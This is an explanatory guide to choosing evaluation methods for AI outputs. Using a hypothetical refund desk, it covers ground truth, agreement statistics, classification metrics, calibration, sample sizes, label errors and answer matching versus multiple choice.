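# Choosing an evaluation method for AI outputs: output type and available ground truth

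## What must an evaluator know before choosing a method?

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and having a grader score the output. The output can be a single word, a page of text or a decision about somebody's money. The grader can be a short program, a person with a checklist, or another language model (an "LLM judge"). Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for any logic that scores some aspect of performance. A score can be pass or fail, points on a scale, or a preference for one output over another.

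Every grader compares the output with something. Ground truth is the verdict on an output that the evaluation treats as correct. That verdict can be wrong. If an employee mislabels a message, the evaluation will count a right answer as wrong. Some evaluations also have no reference answer, which is a stored correct answer. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into the input, the criteria, a reference answer and the generated content, and treats all but the generated content as optional.

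The choice of method depends mostly on how many different outputs would count as correct, and on what evidence exists to check them against.

### The refund desk

A hypothetical online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. An AI assigns each request to one of eight categories, such as "damaged item" or "parcel not delivered". It then drafts a reply to the customer and recommends that the shop approve the refund, deny it, or escalate the case to a member of staff. The recommendation goes into an approval workflow, where a person or system accepts, refuses or passes on a request before it takes effect. All figures for the refund desk, here and later, are illustrative.

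One message produces a category, a text and a decision, and a method that suits one of these outputs can be useless for another.

### Output openness

Output openness is the number of different outputs that would count as correct for one input. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question Q, and let R be the model's response. Evaluation means deciding whether R belongs to A, and openness is the size of A.

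Sometimes only one output is correct. For example, if a customer writes that a mug arrived in pieces, the only correct category is "damaged item". A program can then evaluate the model's output by comparing it with the correct category.

A often has many members that mean the same thing. Suppose a customer asks a shop on a Tuesday when the money will arrive, and the shop's policy is five working days. "Five working days", "within a working week" and "by next Tuesday" are all right. String comparison would mark two of them wrong, whichever one the shop had stored as its reference answer. In mathematics, as Chandak and colleagues point out, a program can often test by rule whether two expressions are equal, even though a correct answer has infinitely many equivalent forms. Ordinary language has no such rules for equivalence, and nobody can list every paraphrase in advance.

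The whole reply to the customer with the broken mug is even more open-ended. Good replies can differ in content as well as wording. One might apologise and confirm the refund in two lines, while another might offer a replacement and explain how to send photographs. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, call such answers "alternative-correct" and illustrate them with the request to name three cities in Europe. Paris, Rome and Oslo would be a correct answer, and so would Lisbon, Vienna and Athens, though the two lists have no city in common.

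Quality also comes in degrees here. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight ordered classes, with fully correct answers at the top. If the question asks for three European cities, the next class adds accurate extra material, such as a note on where each city lies. Below that are incomplete answers (two cities instead of three), then answers that mix correct content with a false claim (a list that includes a non-European city). Answers that are plainly wrong or contradict the question come last. The researchers accept that some applications may need to reorder neighbouring classes. A refund desk might well do so, because a customer may prefer a short reply that leaves out the return address to four accurate paragraphs. A reply that promises money the policy excludes is worse than either. Someone has to decide where on this scale "correct" begins. Chandak and colleagues assume that every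 response is either right or wrong, which gives A a sharp boundary, but that assumption is doubtful for replies like these.

Nobody can count the acceptable replies to an angry customer, but an evaluator can often tell which of two prompts has more acceptable answers. *Generation Space Size* (Yu, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to build 9,300 pairs of prompts. "Name a land animal" has more correct answers than "What is the fastest land animal?", and "Write an email" has more than "Write an email to Dan", because each added requirement reduces the number of acceptable answers. For a quick check on a single prompt, an evaluator can ask people whether it has more than one good answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did this for 100 user queries, with three people per query judging whether it could reasonably have several different, similarly valid answers. A majority said yes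 for 89% of the queries, and at least one person said yes for every query, so people can disagree about whether a question is open.

Openness is easy to confuse with format and with difficulty of checking. A fixed list of categories does not guarantee a single correct label. If a customer complains that a parcel came late and broken, for example, both categories are defensible. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically where objective grading criteria are hard to define. Openness and difficulty of checking often go together, but an answer can be easy to check even when many answers are correct. In the European cities example, the number of correct answers is huge, and a program with a list of cities can check any of them. Sebastian Raschka, who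 writes on machine learning, similarly notes that a model's code can vary freely and still receive a clear score, because a program can run it.

### What there is to check against

The evaluator therefore cannot choose a method based on openness alone, although some guides, including *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), start from the structure of the output. The evaluator also has to ask what evidence exists about each output.

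A human label is a person's judgment of an output. Usually several people rate each item, and the evaluator merges their ratings into one "gold label". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines this procedure. Merging works well when each item has one correct rating. But if a rater finds both "helpful" and "not helpful" reasonable for a reply, and the form accepts only one answer, the label records only whichever one the rater picks.

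A system signal is evidence from software records or later events. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a travel agent program ends a conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The refund desk has payment records, a log of the edits staff make to drafts, and chargebacks, which occur when a customer's bank reverses a card payment.

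Sometimes no ground truth is available. The team may not have paid anyone to label the outputs, a problem that money would fix. But Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that for abstract concepts no directly observable, universally agreed labels exist, so even a large budget would yield only opinions about "fairness" or "empathy" without settling what the words should mean.

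Crossing the refund desk's three outputs with these kinds of evidence gives nine situations.

| Output | Human label | System signal | No ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed category** | Two employees read the message and choose a category | The carrier's scan shows that a "parcel not delivered" did arrive | Messages about a new product that nobody has yet reviewed |
| **Free-form text** | A team leader scores the reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria | An employee rewrites half the draft before sending it | A reply in a language that no employee reads, to a customer who never writes back |
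| **Approval decision** | A senior employee decides the same case without seeing the AI's recommendation | A chargeback follows a denied refund | A denied customer leaves quietly, and nobody learns whether the shop owed the money |

An output can move across a row as ground truth becomes available. A denial has no ground truth on the day the AI recommends it, but may acquire a system signal when the bank writes six weeks later. The approval decision has its own row because acting on it changes which events can follow, even though it looks like a fixed category with three options. For example, a chargeback can follow a refused refund but rarely follows an approved one.

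Research benchmarks have mostly tested tasks whose answers are easy to compare. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching with a stored answer, 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. A shop that borrows its methods from this literature will therefore find far fewer for evaluating its replies than for checking its categories.

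### The two errors a grader can make

A pass/fail grader can fail a good output or pass a bad one. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails.

Suppose the refund desk has 1,000 draft replies, 900 good and 100 bad. An automatic grader passes 810 of the good ones and fails 60 of the bad ones, so its sensitivity is 810/900, or 0.90, and its specificity is 60/100, or 0.60. It gives the right verdict on 870 drafts. A grader that passes everything is right on 900, but it is worthless because it never catches a bad draft. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is 0.50 for the first grader and zero for the second, the same as for a coin toss.

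Making a grader stricter usually trades one error for the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes the same inverse relation in diagnostic tests, the field from which both terms come. There the "positive" cases are the sick patients. For a grader they are the good outputs, and in a search for fraudulent refund requests they would be the frauds, so that sensitivity becomes the share of frauds found. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* notes that the choice of positive class is arbitrary and depends on the purpose. An evaluator therefore has to state it. (Recall is another name for sensitivity, while precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, also depends on the base rate, meaning how common such cases are.)

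Calculating either figure requires ground truth. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that both should usually describe a test only relative to a reference standard. If a senior employee at the refund desk decides which drafts count as good, the grader's sensitivity of 0.90 means that it passes 90% of the drafts that employee would pass, including those the employee would pass by mistake.

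### Agreement beyond chance

A common way to check how far to trust the employee's ratings is to have a second person rate the same outputs. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same 100 replies. They both pass the same 70 and both fail the same 10. Of the remaining 20, each passes ten that the other fails. They agree on 80 of the 100 replies, so their raw agreement is 80%.

Much of that would happen by luck. Ana passes 80 replies in all, and so does Ben. If each scattered 80 passes and 20 fails at random, both would pass a given reply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Expected agreement is the sum, 68%. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement achieved above chance and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

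kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ana and Ben's agreement is much closer to chance than "80%" suggests because of how many replies they pass. If they had both passed 40 replies, both failed 40, and again split evenly on 20, raw agreement would still be 80%, but expected agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.60. No single value of kappa is good enough for every purpose, and it is risky to compare kappas between a task where nearly everything passes and one where half does.

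Scott's pi uses the same formula as kappa but computes expected agreement from the two raters' combined pass rate. For Ana and Ben it is also 0.375, because they pass equally often. If Ana alone passed all 20 disputed replies, she would pass 90 and Ben would pass 70. Pi would stay at 0.375, but kappa would rise to about 0.41 because it uses each rater's own pass rate. That increase is odd, because the disagreement would now be systematic. Chandak and colleagues use Scott's pi to compare automatic graders with human ones.

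Published agreement scores vary a good deal, even among careful reviewers. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the benchmark papers in their study reviewed twice by experts using a detailed codebook, and a chance-corrected measure of agreement averaged 0.524.

### Validity, reliability and cost

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, the consistency of scores when a measurement is repeated. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. Random error harms reliability, and systematic error harms validity (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*). A program that fails every reply without the word "sorry" is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same reply the same verdict, but its verdicts are almost no evidence of whether the customer received the right information. People can fail in the same way. If Ana and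 Ben both believe that the return window is 30 days when it is 14, they will agree on the point and both be wrong.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) stresses in its primer on test theory that validity belongs to a particular use of the scores, so nobody can certify a rubric as valid once and for all. The primer describes two threats to validity identified by the psychometrician Samuel Messick. A test can leave out part of what it should measure, as when a rubric for refund replies covers tone but omits policy. Scores can also depend on something irrelevant, as when a grader favours long replies. The primer also presents validation as a chain of inferences. If the shop scores 200 replies in March and wants to let the AI send its drafts unreviewed, it must infer that the scores reflect the quality of those replies, that the replies resemble other cases of the same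 kind, that good scores carry over to live customers, and that all this justifies removing the reviewer. A March sample contains no replies from the Christmas rush, so the second inference could fail even if the scoring is perfect.

An evaluator should estimate how much money, staff time and delay a method would involve. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) lists feasibility and usability alongside validity and reliability as criteria for good measurement, and these are the parts of feasibility that an evaluator can quantify. At two minutes per reply, reading all 10,000 would take one person about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work, and having a second person read each reply would double that. Anthropic's guide describes program checks as fast and cheap, but they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model graders are more flexible but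 cost more than code, and human graders are slow and expensive.

The three measures conflict. NAAIMES warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. The refund desk could count apologies in all 10,000 replies for almost nothing, and could easily start treating the count as a measure of service.

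## How is a fixed-category output scored when correct labels exist?

Once correct labels exist, a fixed-category output is the cheapest kind to score because a program only has to count matches. The main expense is producing the labels. An employee who spends thirty seconds on each message needs about eight hours to label 1,000.

Suppose the refund desk's AI also flags messages that look fraudulent. An experienced employee labels 1,000 messages and finds 50 frauds. The AI flagged 40 of those 50, and it also flagged 95 honest customers. Those numbers fill a confusion matrix, a table of what the AI said against what was true:

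| | AI flags | AI does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| **Honest** | 95 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. The last column shows a system that never flags anything.

| Measure | Formula | The AI | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 89.5% | 95% |
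| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 30% | undefined |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.43 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 85% | 50% |

The AI has lower accuracy than a system that does nothing, just as the reply grader had lower accuracy than one that passes everything. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving each class half the weight. It equals (J + 1) / 2, where J is Youden's J.

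F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. It leaves out true negatives, so its value depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If the shop made "honest" the positive class, F1 would be 0.94 for the same 1,000 verdicts.

### The base rate

Now suppose that fraud makes up 20% of messages and the AI's error rates stay the same. Of 200 frauds it flags 160, and of 800 honest messages it flags 80. Precision is 160/240, or 67%, up from 30%, although the AI has not improved. With b for the base rate:

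precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculate that the same recall and specificity give a precision of 89% when half the cases are positive and 0.8% when one in a thousand is. A vendor who tests a fraud flag on a sample with a much higher share of fraud than customers' data can therefore truthfully report a much higher precision than customers will get.

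Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue on these grounds for using balanced accuracy to choose between classifiers. Balanced accuracy stays at 85% in both of the shop's scenarios. But the employee who works through the flagged messages needs to know how many will be false alarms, and only precision at the shop's own base rate shows that. The formula also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true if a wave of fraud involves a new trick.

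### Errors with different costs

If a missed fraud costs the shop $60 and a false alarm costs $3 in staff time, the AI's errors cost 10 × $60 + 95 × $3 = $885 per 1,000 messages. A stricter version catches only 30 frauds but raises only 20 false alarms. Its errors cost more, at 20 × $60 + 20 × $3 = $1,260, even though its accuracy (96%) and F1 (0.60) are both better.

Cost-weighted error is the better measure whenever the two mistakes have clearly different consequences and someone can estimate the ratio between them, which rarely has to be exact. Here the two versions tie when a missed fraud costs 7.5 times as much as a false alarm, so the shop only needs to know whether its own ratio is above or below 7.5. If the amounts vary a lot from case to case, it can weight each missed fraud by the money lost. In a simulation by Baygin and colleagues, with misses 20 times as costly as false alarms,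 the cut-off with the best F1 had the highest cost of the five they compared.

If there is no agreed ratio, evaluators should at least report recall and precision side by side, as the practitioner's guide *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* recommends.

### Several categories

An evaluator computes an F1 score for each of the desk's eight refund categories, treating that category as the positive class. The macro average is the unweighted mean of the eight scores. For the micro average, the evaluator pools the counts from all categories and computes one F1 from the totals. With one label per message, micro F1 equals accuracy, because every mistake is a false positive for the category the AI chose and a false negative for the correct category.

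Micro F1 and macro F1 can differ widely on the same test. Baygin and colleagues construct a test with categories of 800, 150 and 50 cases and F1 scores of 0.94, 0.73 and 0.44. Micro F1 is 0.89 and macro F1 is 0.71. The choice of measure can also change which system scores higher. In *From Synthetic to Native*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on real customer messages to a delivery company, sorted into 17 categories of uneven size. The older language model XLM-R scored higher than the much larger Qwen-Max-Preview on micro F1 (91.9% to 91.2%) but lower on macro F1 (90.2% to 91.5%).

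He and his colleagues chose micro F1 as their main measure because the company cares most about how many messages reach the right place. Macro F1 suits a company with a rare category that it must not get wrong, such as "product caused an injury". It is also noisier, because if the test contains ten such messages, a single mistake changes that category's recall by ten percentage points. The eight separate scores are worth reporting either way.

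Language models can also return a label that is not on the list. In *TRACER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given 150 categories and invented seven more, including "pause_music". The scoring program should count these as errors, because dropping outputs it cannot match raises the score.

### Records with several fields

If the desk wants the AI to fill in a record from each message, with the order number, amount, and a list of the damaged items, each field needs its own test of correctness. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) attaches a scoring rule to every field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may differ by a small tolerance, and a language model judges whether "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same name. *ExtractBench* also separates omission, where the AI leaves out a value that is in the document, from hallucination, where it supplies one that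 isn't. The distinction matters at a refund desk because a blank order number prompts someone to look it up, while an invented one may send money to the wrong person.

When the output is a list, the grader first pairs the extracted items with the true ones, ignoring order, and then computes precision and recall. If a customer reports a broken mug, plate and bowl and the AI lists a mug, a plate and a spoon, precision and recall are both two thirds.

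A record can be valid and still contain wrong values. On sports results, 90% of the models' outputs in ExtractBench were valid records, but only 12.5% of fields passed. Part of that gap comes from strict scoring, since a structural error in a nested list could fail the whole list even when most of its values were right. Pooling also affects the results. The overall pass rate was 4.6%, but one financial form with 369 fields made up 84% of everything scored, and no model produced a valid record for it. Without that form the rate was 28%. The models all date from 2025, so these figures are more useful for understanding scoring than for judging current systems. Labeling such records is slow, and annotators spent eight hours on each financial filing.

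### Stated probabilities

An AI can also say how sure it is, for example "80% likely to be fraud". The Brier score measures how good such numbers are:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when fraud is rare. If 5% of messages at the refund desk are fraudulent, an AI that forecasts 5% for every message scores 0.0475, even though it cannot tell any two messages apart. An AI's score should therefore be compared with the score of that constant 5% forecast.

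A calibration curve shows where an AI's stated probabilities are too high or too low. The evaluator groups messages by stated probability and plots each group's average against the share that turned out to be fraud. If only 30 of 100 messages marked "about 75%" are frauds, the AI is overconfident in that range. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Baygin and colleagues built three sets of probabilities that ranked 5,000 cases identically and had the same accuracy, 76.9%, yet one set was well calibrated, one underconfident and one overconfident. A common one-number summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the groups' stated probabilities and the actual shares. The result depends on how the cases are grouped. For the well-calibrated set, it rose from 0.013 with ten groups to 0.019 with twenty.

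Language models' stated probabilities are not reliable by default. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% for every conjecture. Still, a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, so the estimates were useful for deciding what to try first.

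Difficulty seems to affect calibration a great deal, and open conjectures are an extreme case. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found the most overconfidence on hard tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the only human tester.

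The refund desk can keep the order of the AI's probabilities but replace the numbers with the fraud rates it observes in each group of labelled messages. It would have to redo this when the mix of easy and hard cases changes.

### How many labels are enough

A score measured on a sample has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n independent items, the margin at 95% confidence is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels. Using a slightly more careful formula, Baygin and colleagues find that measuring an accuracy of 95% takes 480 labels for a margin of two percentage points and 1,840 for a margin of one.

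In a metric's margin of error, n is the number of items in that metric's denominator. The refund desk's accuracy of 89.5% is based on 1,000 messages and has a margin of about two points. Its recall is based on only 50 frauds, so the interval runs from 67% to 89%. Estimating recall to within five points would take about 250 frauds, or about 5,000 randomly chosen messages. An alternative that takes less labeling is to add known frauds from the files, measure recall on those, measure specificity on ordinary messages, and put both into the precision formula with the real base rate. This works only if the frauds on file resemble the undetected ones.

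The rough formula is unreliable for small samples. If the AI gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals remained reliable on small tests where the usual intervals failed.

Treating related items as independent can make the standard error too small. A thousand messages may include forty about one delayed lorry, and the AI will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong, so they provide much less information than forty unrelated messages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for such clusters, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. Evaluators can also adjust for this by resampling whole clusters, such as all messages about one lorry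 or from one customer, when computing the interval. Many evaluators make no such adjustment. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

When the shop compares two systems, it should run both on the same messages. Suppose the current AI is right on 895 of 1,000 messages and a new one on 915. If the shop treats these as separate samples, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.6, so it could be luck. But on most messages the systems are both right or both wrong, and those messages don't help show which is better. Suppose only the new system is right on 35 messages and only the old one on 15. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in a hundred tries. McNemar's test calculates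 this probability, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a version of it for small pass/fail comparisons. Pairing the results also reduces the margin of error on the difference to 1.4 points.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under his example's assumptions, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The number depends on how often the systems disagree. For two systems that differ on only 5% of messages, as here, the formula gives about 440.

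### Wrong labels

These scores assume that the labels are right. If 5% of the labels in a two-category test are wrong at random, a perfect AI scores 95%. Systems that are actually 99% and 97% accurate score 94.1% and 92.3%, so the gap shrinks slightly but the ranking stays the same. Label errors distort the scores for rare classes more. If the employee mistakenly marks ten honest messages as fraud and the AI flags one of them, the AI's measured recall drops from 80% to 68%.

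The ranking of systems changes when label errors follow a pattern that some systems have learned. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), an early audit, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. Correcting these labels did not change the rankings. According to *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which summarises that audit, smaller models overtook larger ones only when mislabelled items made up more of the test.

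More thorough audits have since found much higher rates. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best-known image classification test, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's score rose by 5.1 points, while that of EVA-02, the top model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose by 0.05. The general-purpose model SigLIP2 also moved ahead of two models that had beaten it on the old labels. Some of the increase in scores comes from the new scoring method, which accepts any correct label when an image shows several objects.

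*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an even larger check, in which seven student volunteers spent about two years reviewing all 400,000 labels in the standard test of document classification. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. In 3.8% of all cases a different category was correct, so even a perfect classifier whose answers happened to match the labels on every other doubtful page could score only about 96%. The published record is 98.8%, so the leading model must be reproducing some of the errors.

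Checking every label is rarely practical, so auditors look for items where models agree with each other but disagree with the label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, the figure was 24%, and the original answer was right in 65% of the flagged cases. A person therefore has to check each flag before changing a label. The method also misses errors that the models share. Larson and Leach found that models trained on their documents were confident in the wrong labels.

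The same logic makes it risky to build a "hard" test from items that models fail, since a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong and found that 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11% of all images. If the refund desk collects its AI's failures into a test set, it should relabel them first.

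### Test sets that do not match the job

Even with correct labels, a test set is a poor guide to a model's performance if its messages differ from those the model will handle. A study by He and colleagues compared real customer messages with machine-translated ones, which have fewer misspellings and less shorthand. Most models scored one to three points higher on the translations. The gap may overstate the effect of tidy language, because the researchers had translated only messages that two other models classified correctly. Larger differences in the data affect scores more. Image-based classifiers trained on Larson and Leach's documents, which all come from tobacco litigation, lost up to 28 points on documents from elsewhere. For the shop, the safest test set is a random sample of recent messages, with extra ones from rare categories.

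Leaks, by contrast, make a system look better than it is. Larson and Leach found that 35% of test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, often the same form filled in differently. At the refund desk, this happens when a customer's first message is used as an example in the AI's prompt and the follow-up is in the test. Keeping all messages about one order in either the prompt or the test prevents this. Leaks from public tests into a model's training data are harder to see, but wrong labels can expose them, since skill alone wouldn't lead a model to agree with a wrong label. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, one model matched the wrong label on 78% of the detected errors, while its peers did so on 38%. Either memorised answers or heavy tuning to the test would explain the difference.

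Scores can also mislead when the categories don't cover every item. About 5% of Larson and Leach's documents fit none of the 16 categories. In the test set, 54 pages show only a notice that the image is not available online, and 43 of them are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified all 54 pages as advertisements, so each was scored as correct on 43 of them.

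The right category for a customer message can also depend on how much of the conversation the labeller reads. *Enhancing Customer Service Chatbots with Context-Aware NLU through Selective Attention* (2025) gives the example of a customer who writes "contact customer care". The label is a request for an agent if the labeller reads only that line, but a refund if they read the whole conversation. Before labelling starts, the shop has to decide how much the labeller will read, and it has to show the AI the same text. It should also provide an "other" category, allow two labels where both apply, and leave room for cases where careful raters legitimately disagree. If "other" starts to grow, the shop should revise the list of categories before retraining the AI.

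## Should an open question be turned into a closed one?

Evaluators often rewrite open questions as multiple choice because the answers are easier to score. Instead of asking the refund desk's AI when a customer will get the money, the shop could ask it to pick from "24 hours", "five working days", "30 days" and "never". A program can then compare the AI's choice with the correct option, and nobody has to decide whether "by next Tuesday" means the same as "five working days".

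Turning an open question into a closed one also changes the task. The AI only has to tell the right answer from three wrong ones instead of producing it, and customers don't send a list of options with their questions. Evaluators long accepted this because they had no cheap way to grade free answers, but a language model can now judge whether a free answer means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching, and the evidence favours it over multiple choice for questions with one short correct answer.

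### What the options give away

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It did far better than chance on new items from well-known tests:

| Test | Number of options | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
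| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |

Some of the clues are easy to spot. In one MMLU-Pro biology question, the correct option is much longer than the other nine. In a physics question, the correct answer is "0" and every other option has a unit. Adding wrong options doesn't solve the problem. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to extend MMLU's four options to ten, and accuracy from the options alone rose slightly even though chance fell from 25% to 10%. GoldenSwag is a version of an older test, cleaned up partly to remove such clues.

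A trained classifier shows that the clues exist, but a model that also sees the question may not use them. Without that training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But models that reason at length can go beyond surface clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gives examples of a model working out the missing question from the options.

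Answer options can also let a model select the correct answer despite a wrong calculation. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that computed a value far from the truth, noted it was not on the list, and chose the nearest option, which was correct.

### How much scores rise

Guessing explains part of the rise, and an evaluator can subtract it. Suppose an AI can answer 60% of a set of questions unaided and guesses the rest from four options. It should score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. If it scores 90%, the other 20 points come from something else in the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) applied this correction to 27 models and 15 tests. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before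 reasoning, and nearly every model beat its guess-corrected score. Picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without. The gap may be too large, however, because a rule-based program graded the free answers, and such programs reject many correct answers.

Studies that used language models to grade the free answers found smaller gaps. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), removing the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, lowered the average accuracy of 11 models from 66% to 51%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a drop of 16 to 17 points on questions about the day's news. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a gap of 9.2 points on MMLU but no significant gap on another test of factual recall. The gap varies too much for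 an evaluator to convert a multiple-choice score into an open-ended one by subtracting a fixed amount.

Answer options sometimes lead a model to a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) put the same questions about audio recordings to five models, both as multiple choice and as open questions. In 19% of cases a model was right only in multiple choice, and in 6% it was right only on the open question. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer in multiple choice.

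Inflated scores would matter less if every system gained equally, since the shop mostly wants to know which system is better, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. When Chandak and colleagues switched 17 models from multiple choice to free answers, several changed rank. Commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, and some open models fell, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs. The news study found the same order in both formats, but it compared only six chatbots, and its free-answer check covered a single day. Multiple-choice rankings are probably reliable only when the systems' scores are far apart.

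### Answer matching compared with the alternatives

In answer matching, the AI is given only the question and replies freely. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and returns "match" or "no match". It does not need to check whether the reference is true. Under Chandak and colleagues' prompt, a reply matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference, in any wording, and numbers may differ by up to 1%. For example, the reply "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the other way round.

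They first tested this on hard mathematics problems from the MATH test, where a program can check free answers by rule. They compared each method's verdicts with the program's, using Scott's pi:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Picking the option the model rates most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
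| Large model (DeepSeek-V3) judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Small model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) matching | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching | 0.98 |

DeepSeek-V3 appears twice, scoring 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Without the reference answer, the judge has to solve the problem to grade it. The true-or-false method gave nearly the same overall accuracy as matching (about 50% against 52%) but often passed different problems, so a grader can produce a plausible average and still be wrong about individual answers.

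The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice because it required a fresh attempt, while the matchers graded the same replies as the program. A model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But this chance variation would produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model passed the multiple-choice question although its free answer was wrong.

The answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies per test by hand. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Judges without a reference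 did worse, mostly because they passed wrong answers, and multiple choice did worse still. The human graders also used the reference answers, so their agreement with the matchers doesn't show that the reference answers are correct or complete.

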